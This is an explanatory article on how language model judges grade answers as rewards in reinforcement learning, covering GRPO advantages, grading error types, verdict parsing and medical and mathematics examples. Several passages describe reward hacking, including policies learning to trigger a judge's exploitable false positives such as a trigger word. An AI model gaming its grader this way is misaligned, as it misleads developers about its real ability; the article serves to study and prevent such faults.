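# Reliability of language model judges used as reward signals in reinforcement learning

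## Reinforcement learning with graded answers

A language model judge is a language model that grades another language model's answers. In reinforcement learning, its grades serve as the reward, the number that the other model is trained to increase, so that model can learn the judge's mistakes. Developers use such judges when a question has a right answer but no simple program can recognise it. Many medical questions are of this kind, partly because one condition often has several names.

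The model being trained is usually called the *policy*. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Training changes these probabilities. Because each token is drawn at random, the same policy will usually give ten different answers if it is asked the same question ten times, and some will be better than others.

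### The training loop

In each round, the policy writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then writes the answers for the next round. The policy learns only from the scores on its own answers, not from worked solutions.

To train R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). That comes to more than five million graded answers, so the grader has to be a machine. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

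Most versions of the loop restrain how much the policy changes. One method caps how far a single update can move the policy, and another subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that earlier copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without setting a limit on it. Neither method corrects a reward that consistently pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

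### Preferences, rules and judges

The grader can be a *reward model* based on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to predict which answer people would prefer. It scores each answer on a continuous scale. This suits requests that have no single right answer, such as a letter or a poem, but the score measures overall appeal, and an appealing answer can be false. DeepSeek also found that training for too many steps with a preference-based reward could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains reward without doing the intended task, so DeepSeek used that reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

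DeepSeek graded mathematics and code with a *rule-based checker*, a program that grades without a language model. For mathematics, the policy puts its final number in a marked box and the program compares it with the known answer. For code, the program runs the policy's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large training runs.

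In this setting, a language model judge does the job of a rule-based checker. The judge receives the question, the policy's answer and a *reference answer*, which the developers take as correct. It decides whether the two answers agree in meaning and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0 (judge prompts and reward rules differ in detail). The judge doesn't have to solve the problem. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that comparing an answer with an expert's reference is typically easier than grading it without one, a task they consider as hard as finding the first mistake in a piece of reasoning.

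Developers can combine all of these sources of reward. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage with more than 20 kinds of task, in which rules, a preference-trained reward model and a judge with reference answers each supplied part of the reward. The judge was an existing general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. *General-Reasoner* (2025) instead describes a small, 1.5-billion-parameter judge trained only to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

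### Why rules fail on free text

Suppose the reference answer is "myocardial infarction" and the policy writes "heart attack". The terms mean the same thing, and the diagnosis-matching prompt in *Green Shielding* (2026) matches them as one diagnosis. A program that compares strings finds no match and returns 0.

A developer could add a list of aliases, but it would have to be very long. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, notes that a correct response may be a full sentence, an abbreviation, a synonym or an equivalent medical phrase, all of which exact matching would reject. Accepting any response that contains the reference does not help much either. If the reference is "myocardial infarction", this rule would still reject "heart attack", and it would accept a response that mentions myocardial infarction only to rule it out.

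Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a looser rule while training a medical model. On a hand-checked sample of 200 gradings, the rule was right 70.5% of the time in the first stage of training and 74.5% in the second. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, was right 96.5% and 94.5% of the time. The gap is far too wide to be explained by the small sample.

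The pattern is similar outside medicine, and most errors are rejections of correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports results for two rule-based checkers on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions whose answers are less regular than those of standard mathematics problems. Of the answers the checkers accepted, 98% to 100% were correct, but one checker accepted only 35% of the correct answers and the other only 47%.

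Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. For exam questions across many college subjects, the share was 45.4%. The reference answers in their mathematics test sets averaged between 34 and 54 words, compared with about one word in the benchmarks used to develop rule-based training.

Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, because a rule can grade them by comparing letters. Chen and colleagues started from 192,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions but rewrote about 40,000 of them as open questions, arguing that a model can easily guess the right option without proper reasoning. Open questions make guessing harder, but their free-text answers need a judge.

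### The advantage, with eight answers

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy question nearly every answer earns it, and on a hard one it marks a rare success. The update therefore works with the *advantage*, which is how far an answer's reward lies above or below what one would expect on that question. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and used the average reward of the policy's own answers to the same question. They called the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and its advantage is

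advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

where the group is the set of answers to one question. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The size sets the strength of the push.

Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct and the judge gets every verdict right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

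If the judge also accepts one of the six wrong answers, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The wrongly accepted answer moves from −0.58 to +1.29, so training now encourages it instead of discouraging it. The two correct answers fall from +1.73 to +1.29. The wrong answer now has the same value as each correct one, so it receives a third of the upward push.

The opposite mistake, rejecting one of the two correct answers, lowers that answer's advantage from +1.73 to −0.38 and leaves the other as the only answer that training reinforces.

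| Verdicts on the group | Group mean | Standard deviation | Each accepted answer | Each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight right | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong answer accepted | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct answer rejected | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

(These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. The convention matters a little, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead would turn +1.73 and −0.58 into +1.62 and −0.54.)

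When rewards are either 1 or 0, the formula simplifies. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) shows that if *p* is the share of accepted answers in the group, every accepted answer gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and every rejected one gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The rarer accepted answers are, the more strongly each one is reinforced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

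When a question is too hard for the policy, all eight answers may be wrong. If the judge rejects all eight, the rewards are identical and the advantages are zero. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations need a convention; Su and colleagues set the advantages to zero.) The policy then learns nothing from the question, which is harmless. But if the judge mistakenly accepts one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would have got, so the policy receives a strong signal from a question that should have given it none.

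Li and colleagues also rewrite the GRPO objective as a contrast between the accepted and rejected answers in a group. The update raises the probabilities of the accepted answers relative to those of the rejected ones. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the update applies to the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and it also reinforces false steps in accepted answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, GRPO makes the policy more likely to earn the reward than the model it started from. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives, because the proof holds for any reward of 1 or 0.

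### Kinds of grading error

A *false positive* is a verdict that accepts a wrong answer, such as "pulmonary embolism" when the reference is "myocardial infarction". A *false negative* is a verdict that rejects a correct answer, such as "heart attack" for the same reference. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Youden's index, 1 − FPR − FNR, combines the two rates into one number.

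These rates are easy to misread because each has its own denominator. In the example above, the judge accepted one of six wrong answers, a false positive rate of 17%. Yet one in three of the rewarded answers was wrong, because the policy had written more wrong answers than correct ones. The same judge would do less damage to a stronger policy, which would write fewer wrong answers.

Developers also have some choice in what counts as a wrong verdict. Gupta and Joshi note that if they want sound reasoning, accepting a correct conclusion reached through flawed steps is a false positive. A judge can also compare an answer faithfully with the reference and still return a bad verdict because the reference is mistaken.

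*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws a second distinction, between random and systematic errors, which is independent of the first and probably matters more for training. Errors are *random* if the chance of a wrong verdict depends on nothing about the question or the answer except whether the answer is correct. A grader that rejected each correct answer with a probability of one in five would make random errors, and researchers simulate them this way, by flipping rewards with a fixed probability. Real judges rarely make purely random errors. A judge that gives different verdicts on the same answer when run twice comes close, but its verdicts presumably change more often on borderline answers than on clear ones, in which case its errors are not strictly random.

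A *systematic* error depends on some property of the question or the answer. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) documents one made by GPT-5.4-mini when checking whether medical sources supported particular claims. One source had strong evidence that antibiotics do not improve persisting symptoms in the common cold and in acute purulent rhinitis. The claim used the terms "acute rhinosinusitis" and "longer-term symptom duration". The judge treated the difference in wording as a difference in substance and marked the claim as unsupported, although expert annotators had marked it as supported. Because this kind of false negative follows a pattern, a policy can learn to avoid it by using words that the judge recognises.

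An *exploitable* error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues altered an otherwise exact arithmetic checker so that it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". A policy will occasionally write that word by chance. When it does so in a wrong answer, the answer earns a reward of 1, its advantage turns positive, and the policy becomes more likely to write the word again.

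Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive an opening only if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They cite a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. The policy doesn't control the size of the reference answer, and getting within one of a large number is about as hard as getting it exactly right, so the policy gains little from the fault.

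If the judge's errors are random, its rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers stay the same throughout training, whatever the policy writes. If the errors are systematic, these rates can change, because the policy comes to write more of the answers that the judge wrongly accepts, or fewer of those that it wrongly rejects. An error rate measured before training may therefore not hold for the answers the policy writes later.

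## How a yes-or-no judge produces the reward

The judge is one of several small programs that run in sequence to turn the policy's answer into an update. A fault in any of them changes the reward and may look the same as a bad verdict in the training curves.

### One answer, step by step

One training question for HuatuoGPT-o1, Chen and colleagues' medical model, describes a 51-year-old man who has had worsening breathlessness and fatigue for two months. His ECG shows an irregularly irregular rhythm without P waves, and his left ventricle is enlarged and pumps weakly. The question asks for the most likely cause of his heart condition, and the reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", a persistent fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles. If the policy reasons for several hundred words and then answers "long-standing atrial fibrillation", a cardiologist would probably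 accept the answer, because the ECG shows atrial fibrillation, which is one kind of supraventricular tachycardia.

NVIDIA describes the steps for producing the reward in a guide to NeMo Gym, its toolkit for building reinforcement learning environments. The guide's example is a judge that checks whether a model has refused a harmless request, but the toolkit's judges for comparing an answer with a reference work in the same way. First, a program extracts the answer by taking the last text that the policy wrote and discarding the reasoning. If there is no such text, the reward is 0 and the judge does not run.

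Next, the program fills in a template of fixed instructions with blanks for the question, the answer and the reference, and sends the result to the judge as an ordinary request. NVIDIA's example sets the judge's *temperature* to 0, so the judge always writes its most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. The same answer should then get the same verdict nearly every time.

The program has to find the verdict in the judge's text reply. The template requires one of two fixed labels, and the program searches for both and takes whichever appears first as the verdict. This can produce the wrong verdict if the judge writes out its reasoning, because it may mention one label before choosing the other. NVIDIA advises developers to remove the reasoning before the search.

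The program then converts the label into a number, 1 for one label and 0 for the other. The judge may reply without using either label, or the request may fail because a server is down or too slow. NVIDIA's example gives a reward of 0.5 in both cases, but according to the guide, developers of new environments should treat them differently. A failed request contains no information about the answer, so the toolkit can log it separately and leave it out of the results.

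The reward of 0.5 given for an unreadable verdict is usually not neutral after normalization. In a group of eight answers with two accepted and five rejected, the answer with 0.5 gets an advantage of +0.44, so training makes it more likely. With six accepted and one rejected, its advantage is −0.90. If the judge rejects all seven of the others, as can happen on a hard question, its advantage is +2.65, the same as a reward of 1 would give, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

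Su and colleagues normalized differently from GRPO, using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, which mixes many questions. If the judge accepts 30% of the answers in a batch, every accepted answer starts from +1.53 and every rejected one from −0.65, whether the question was easy or hard. A lone success on a hard question then loses the extra weight that GRPO would give it. And a question on which every answer fails still pushes all of those answers down, where GRPO would ignore it. (Some training algorithms go on to subtract a second, per-question average, which undoes part of this.)

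If the judge accepted "long-standing atrial fibrillation", the last step, the update, reinforces both that answer and the several hundred words of reasoning that the judge may never have seen.

### Exam questions without their options

HuatuoGPT-o1 dates from December 2024 and uses GPT-4o, now several generations old, as its judge. Its design is still worth knowing because later medical work started from it.

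Chen and colleagues took their multiple-choice questions from two public collections, MedQA and MedMCQA. They removed questions that three small language models all answered correctly, short questions, which they thought needed little reasoning, and questions that asked for the incorrect option or had several correct answers. GPT-4o then removed questions whose answer might not be unique and rewrote the remaining 40,000 or so as open questions with a short standard answer.

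Chen and colleagues used half of these for a first stage without reinforcement learning. GPT-4o wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer, then acted as judge by comparing the answer with the reference. After a rejection, GPT-4o tried again by backtracking, exploring a new path, checking its work or correcting it. It had up to three revisions per attempt and up to three attempts per question. The researchers turned the accepted attempts into worked examples and trained the policy to imitate them, so the judge's decisions affect the policy even before there is any reward. Retrying until an answer passes also gives a lenient judge more chances to err, so the accepted attempts will include false positives from questions GPT-4o kept failing.

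The other half of the questions supplied the reinforcement learning. GPT-4o received the policy's final response and the reference answer, and returned True or False. The rewards were

- 1 if the verdict was True,
- 0.1 if it was False,
- 0 if the response did not think first and then give an answer.

The program then reduced this reward by a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The 0.1 is meant to keep the policy in the required format even when its medical answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues used PPO, under which a difference of 0.1 stays small, but GRPO can magnify it. If seven of eight responses gave wrong but well-formed answers and the eighth gave no answer, GRPO would assign the seven an advantage of +0.38 each and the eighth −2.65. The update would then strongly reinforce formatting even though no response was correct.

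Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on the medical benchmarks from 59.8% to 63.9%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 71.0% to 73.4%. These benchmarks have fixed answer options, so a program can score them, which makes the gain more convincing than a higher score from the training judge would be. It is imperfect evidence for open questions, because the training data also included 4,000 questions in their original multiple-choice form.

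Better evidence that removing the options helps comes from mathematics and physics. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained one small model on questions about the same subjects in different formats. Its average score was 31.8% after training on open questions whose answers were expressions such as matrices or inequalities, and 25.2% after training on multiple-choice questions. Training on the open questions led to a higher score even on a multiple-choice test, 45.5% compared with 34.7%. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that a model given options learns to work backwards from them.

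But removing the options makes the judge's task harder, because in an exam they show how specific an answer should be. "Chronic supraventricular tachycardia" was presumably the only option that fitted the man with the irregular ECG. Without the options, "atrial fibrillation" fits at least as well, and whether it earns 1 or 0.1 depends on how GPT-4o compares the two phrases.

### A small judge trained on a large one's verdicts

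In March 2025, Su and colleagues moved beyond medicine to school mathematics and to exam questions from at least 48 college subjects, again with the wrong options removed. Their first judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the last non-empty line of the policy's response, and had to reply with only yes or no.

Running a 72-billion-parameter judge on every answer takes a lot of compute, but a small judge from the same family gave worse results. The policy reached 62.7% on mathematics with the 72B judge and 58.8% with an untrained 7B judge. Su and colleagues therefore trained the small model to copy the large one. They ran a preliminary round of reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions, with four answers to each and the 72B model as judge. They then fine-tuned a 7B model to predict the 72B model's verdicts on those 160,000 answers, without using any human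 labels.

The answers came from a policy that was improving as it trained, so the small judge was trained on the kind of text it would later grade, including untidy formatting. Su and colleagues then kept the 40,000 questions out of the main experiments.

It worked about as well as its teacher. Across three training algorithms, policies trained with the 7B judge's yes-or-no verdicts scored between 62.0% and 63.0% on mathematics, against 61.6% to 62.7% with the 72B judge. On the multi-subject questions the two were also close, and neither was consistently ahead. (Su and colleagues also tried a graded reward, computed from the probability that the judge assigned to its verdict.)

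Later papers tend to cite the comparison between the judge and a rule-based reward. The rule gave a reward of 1 if the answer contained the reference answer as a string. Both policies started from the same 7B model, which scored 15.0% on the multi-subject test and 43.4% on mathematics before training.

| Training samples | Multi-subject, rule | Multi-subject, 7B judge | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, 7B judge |
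|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| 40,000 | 24.0% | 32.4% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| 80,000 | 18.0% | 34.6% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 65.0% |

At 100,000 samples, the judge-trained policy scored 35.0% on multi-subject questions and the rule-trained policy scored 16.9%. The gap had been only 4.6 points at 20,000 samples. Of the 13.5 points it grew after that, 9.3 came from the rule-trained policy getting worse. A developer who had stopped the rule-based run early would therefore have seen a much smaller advantage for the judge.

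Su and colleagues describe the decline as unstable scaling but don't establish its cause. The policy may have learned to satisfy the string match in ways that didn't improve its final line, the only part that counted in the evaluation. Each cell also seems to come from a single training run. With 6,000 multi-subject test questions, chance in the choice of questions can't explain gaps of this size, but we don't know how much a second run would differ.

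### The evaluator was also the teacher

Su and colleagues based all of these scores on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model whose verdicts had also trained the 7B judge. The judge-trained policy had therefore been trained on 100,000 samples to satisfy a close copy of the model that graded the test, while the rule-trained policy had not. If the 72B model tends to accept vague answers, for example, or answers phrased in a certain way, the 7B judge probably learned to do the same. The policy could then learn to give such answers, and the final test would count them as correct.

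The evaluator was checked by measuring its agreement with GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two graders always agree, was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the multi-subject questions. Agreement this high shows that the 72B model's verdicts were not erratic, but two language models can make the same mistakes, and no expert graded a sample. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which trains policies on judges' verdicts about individual criteria, uses one judge to supply the training rewards and a stronger "golden" judge to evaluate the trained policy. It cautions that agreement with the golden judge does not establish that a verdict is correct.

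The results suggest that the evaluation measured something besides knowledge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a much larger model trained for reasoning, scored 26.6% on the school mathematics test, far below the untrained 7B model's 43.4%. The larger model probably often ended its responses with a line that did not contain the whole answer, since some questions have several parts and the judge was given only the last line. If so, part of what the judge-trained policy learned was to put its answer on the last line. Su and colleagues take low scores like this as proof that the questions are hard, but that seems a less likely explanation.

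Aggarwal and colleagues also found an advantage for the judge, in a similar comparison that better separated the training judge from the evaluation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with complex mathematical answers, using rewards from either a rule-based checker or a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which is an open-weight model from OpenAI. A different model, o3, graded their main benchmark. They also tested the policies on the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers that can be checked without a judge. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 12.5% before training, 5.5% after training with the rule and 22.7% after training with the judge, so the rule-trained policy again ended up worse than it had started. When the training questions had short numerical answers, the choice of grader made little difference, with averages across all tests of 28.7% for the rule and 30.5% for the judge.

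### A general model or a trained judge

Su and colleagues' small judge did as well as a model ten times its size, which suggests that training a special judge is the economical choice. Aggarwal and colleagues reached the opposite recommendation. They tried the small judge from *General-Reasoner* on the questions with complex answers:

| Grader during training | Average over all tests |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 13.3% |
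| Rule-based checker | 16.3% |
| Trained 1.5B judge | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general model | 31.8% |

Training with the small judge left the policy worse than no training. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 168 difficult cases, and the small one agreed with the humans 82.7% of the time, against 95.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. They conclude that even a slightly imperfect judge can ruin a run. "Slightly" understates the small judge's error rate of about one in six, though these cases were harder than average because they were chosen from those on which the rule-based checker and o3 had disagreed. Its mistakes also leaned towards accepting wrong answers. The comparison shows that a 12-point gap in agreement can accompany a large gap in results, with one policy more than doubling its score and the other getting worse.

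The two results may be compatible if a judge's reliability depends on whether its training resembles the answers it will grade. Su and colleagues trained their judge on answers from a similar policy to similar questions. The *General-Reasoner* judge came from a project whose questions mostly have numbers or simple expressions as answers, but it then had to compare matrices and piecewise functions. Another experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues supports this explanation. For judges that rank several answers against one another, training on the policy's own outputs worked better than training on outputs from elsewhere or simply prompting the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

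Chen and colleagues also tried a judge model with 8B parameters, trained on 20,000 of GPT-4o's gradings. Its accuracy was above 90%, but they kept using GPT-4o to produce the reward.

Training takes so many verdicts that developers have reason to prefer small judges, which usually need less compute. Aggarwal and colleagues had their policy write 32 answers to each of 256 questions per step for up to 1,000 steps, which required up to about eight million verdicts in one run. But a model's size is no longer a good guide to how much compute it needs. GPT-OSS-120B uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than an ordinary 7B model does, although it needs far more memory. Su and colleagues copied a 72B judge into a 7B one, but much of their reason for doing so has since weakened.

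### How much the judge sees

Developers must also decide how much of the response to show the judge. Chen and colleagues showed the whole final response without the reasoning before it, and Su and colleagues showed one line. A shorter extract takes less compute to grade and is less likely to include text that might sway the judge, such as a confident summary. It also makes it harder for the policy to get the reward by listing several diagnoses that include the right one.

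Because the judge receives only the last line, a correct answer elsewhere in the response gets no reward. Su and colleagues present their method as free of format requirements because the policy doesn't have to put its answer in a marked box. In practice, the last-line rule is an unstated format requirement. If the response about the man with the irregular ECG names atrial fibrillation and then ends with "He should see a cardiologist urgently", the judge receives only the advice. With enough training, the policy will learn to stop after the diagnosis, which is harmless in an exam but could be harmful in a medical assistant because the patient wouldn't get the advice.

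Neither approach makes the judge check the reasoning. A template can add that instruction, but the judge then has to do the harder task that the reference was supposed to make unnecessary.

Su and colleagues included the question in the template, but Chen and colleagues left it out, so GPT-4o compared the answer with the reference without it. This is often enough, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" match whatever the question was, but some references make sense only in context. A reference of "the left one" or "12" could match or contradict a longer answer depending on the question. The question can also determine how specific a diagnosis has to be. A judge given the ECG findings can work out that atrial fibrillation is the supraventricular tachycardia in this patient. Without them, it has too little information to determine whether the difference between the specific term and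 the general one matters.

A judge that sees the question may start to solve it and, if its answer differs from the reference, may grade against its own answer. This would avoid some grading errors when the reference is wrong but introduce others when the judge is wrong. Hiding the question reduces this risk and saves tokens, which matters over millions of long case descriptions. For medical questions, showing it still seems better, because many diagnoses are correct only for a particular patient.

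### What developers use in 2026

In recent tools and reports, the judge is one grader among several. NVIDIA recommends using a program wherever one will do, including for exact matches, multiple-choice questions and code that can be tested, because programs are faster, cheaper and more stable. It reserves judges for tasks such as deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. NeMo Gym's ready-made judge for comparing answers can run a second pass with the answer and the reference swapped, to catch a judge that favours whichever text comes first. The toolkit also lets developers use the policy's own model as the judge. NVIDIA does this in its tutorial for convenience and notes that production systems typically run a dedicated judge.

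OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service lets customers train its models on their own tasks. The service's reference documentation lists graders that compare strings, measure text similarity, run a Python script or ask a model for a score. The score lies between 0 and 1 unless the customer sets another range. A judge that returns labels, some of which count as a pass, appears only as a component of a combined grader, which uses a formula to turn the results of several graders into one number. Customers can still get a plain yes-or-no judge, but the scoring judge is more direct.

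Aggarwal and colleagues, mostly from Meta, use a method closer to the two founding designs, in which a strong general model compares each answer with a reference. Their method has its own circularity, because GPT-OSS-120B both produced the references and graded the policy against them. The training questions were synthetic and had no known answers, so the model answered each one eight times and judged which attempts agreed. If at least five did, their shared answer became the reference. When the model makes the same mistake in at least five of the eight attempts, that mistake becomes the reference, and even a judge that compares answers perfectly will reward the policy for repeating it.

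## What strict verdict formats prevent

Su and colleagues instruct their judges to reply with YES or NO, without "additional words, punctuation, or explanation", and to reply NO whenever the policy's solution is "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". The one-word limit lets a program read the verdict, while the rule for doubtful cases changes which answers earn a reward. A developer could adopt either without the other, for example by letting the judge explain its verdict while still rejecting every unclear answer.

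The reward formula also counts any output that is neither label as 0, so an unreadable reply has the same effect as a rejection.

### Verdicts that a program cannot read

A judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict may never reach the verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of answers and name the better one in ordinary text. The program reading the replies found no verdict in about 24% of them. Ayyagari attributes this to the judge sometimes repeating itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, which cut off the reply before the verdict.

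Ayyagari then enforced a *schema*, a fixed structure for the reply, with a field for the explanation followed by a verdict field that could hold only "A", "B" or "tie". Software can enforce a schema through *constrained decoding*, where it rules out every token that would break the structure at each step and the judge picks from the remaining tokens. The share of unreadable replies fell to about 0%, and the judge still wrote its explanation first.

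The 24% rate is atypical. Ayyagari had limited the judge's internal reasoning to 128 tokens, the minimum allowance, and thinks a standard allowance would probably have prevented the fault. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave almost no unreadable replies in the same free-text format. It is unclear why the schema worked so well. A judge that repeats itself inside the explanation field would still run out of tokens, so the schema seems to have made repetition less likely.

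If a fault like this occurred in training and unreadable replies earned 0, it would have the same effect as a high false negative rate. Suppose two of a group's eight answers are correct and the judge grades all eight correctly, but the program can't read 24% of its replies. Both correct answers would be rewarded in 0.76², or 58%, of such groups. In another 36%, one of them would get 0, which changes its advantage from +1.73 to −0.38. In the remaining 6%, both would get 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the question. Someone looking only at the average reward couldn't tell this fault from a policy that was worse at the task.

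Asking for a format in the prompt without enforcing it works only for some formats. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked 37 models for verdicts in four formats. When told to, models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put the verdict in double brackets or included a block of JSON (a standard notation for structured data) somewhere in the reply. Few returned only JSON, and the instruction to put the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results. With only 15 items, the test can show which formats are fragile but not how often they fail. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large and leading model of its time, left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in its labels, so Biskupski and Kleber rewrote their parser (the program that finds the verdict in the reply) to handle these errors.

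A parser that accepts only perfect replies discards verdicts whose meaning is plain, while a lenient one relies on guesses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, therefore reports both the share of replies in exactly the required form and the share of expected verdicts that its parser could recover in any form. The parser accepts harmless variants such as "Response A" for "A", but it treats missing, ambiguous or conflicting decisions as invalid and never infers a verdict from free text. A low first rate does no harm if the second is high, but if both are low, the training run is losing verdicts.

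### Verdicts that a program misreads

An unreadable reply at least leaves a trace, because the program can count it. A misread one looks like any other verdict.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used a judge to grade a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to trivia questions. The judge could return CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. Their first results had 190 correct answers and none incorrect. The parser checked for the string "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains that string, so it recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. They noticed the error because a model that small could not plausibly have answered everything correctly, and because they had read transcripts with wrong answers. They fixed the parser by matching whole words and checking for INCORRECT first.

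If a parsing bug turned nearly every verdict into a pass during reinforcement learning, nearly every answer would get a reward of 1. With GRPO, most advantages would be zero, so training would largely stop even though the reward curve looked almost perfect. A developer would probably notice that quickly, but a parser that misreads 3% of verdicts would be much harder to spot.

A one-word format removes most of this risk because the program doesn't have to search the reply. It can test whether the whole reply equals "YES" and treat everything else as a failure. This explains why Su and colleagues' prompt bans punctuation, since "YES." does not equal "YES" unless the program strips the full stop first. The choice of labels also matters. Neither "YES" nor "NO" contains the other, though a search that doesn't match whole words would also find "NO" in "NOT" and "NONE".

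### Hedged verdicts

A judge free to choose its own words may call an answer "partly correct" or "close to the reference", which a program can't convert to a 1 or a 0 without a further rule. The one-word format makes the judge choose a single verdict. Under Su and colleagues' rule, the judge marks doubtful answers incorrect, so if it follows its instructions, its errors on those answers can only be false negatives.

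A verdict format could include a third label for unclear cases, which the program could count separately or leave out of the update, but judges don't use such labels reliably. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had judges check claims against collections of evidence and let them answer that the evidence was conflicting or insufficient. Of 150 claims that the dataset marks as having conflicting evidence, four recent judges still called 21% to 48% supported or refuted, although the prompt forbade this and included three examples of the right label. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the evidence, which refuted the claim for healthy people, included a caveat about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease.

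When Xu asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of them recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had taken a side. Fact-checking is a different task from comparing an answer with a reference, so the percentages won't carry over. But a rule for doubtful cases works only if judges apply it to the cases they can recognise as doubtful, and they probably have difficulty doing so in both tasks. Su and colleagues' version of the rule may be easier to follow, because the judge gives an ordinary NO instead of a special label, but they didn't compare judges with and without it.

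### Vague answers and lists of answers

If the reference is "bacterial meningitis" and the policy writes "meningitis", a lenient judge may accept the answer because it is true, though less specific. A policy could then do well by giving general answers. It could also do well by listing several diagnoses, such as myocardial infarction, pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection, because one of them may well match the reference.

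Su and colleagues' prompt covers both cases with the word "ambiguous", and it also requires the answer and the reference to "match exactly". Taken literally, that requirement would make the judge reject "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction", just as a string comparison would. A more useful grader prompt, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), accepts a short answer only if it is equivalent in meaning "without requiring extra assumptions". This test accepts "heart attack" but rejects "meningitis", because the judge would have to assume that the policy meant the bacterial kind.

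When a response mentioned several answers, Aamir and Bin Adil told their judge to grade only the one the model finally committed to. Their models often changed their answers when a user objected, as in the reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus". String matching accepts this reply because it contains the reference answer, "Mars". The judge and string matching disagreed on 17% of one model's replies and 21% of the other's, and string matching missed many cases in which the model gave up a correct answer. The instruction helps less when a reply lists three diagnoses without choosing one. Aamir and Bin Adil's judge had a separate label, UNCLEAR, for replies that committed to no answer, while Su and colleagues' rule counts them as NO.

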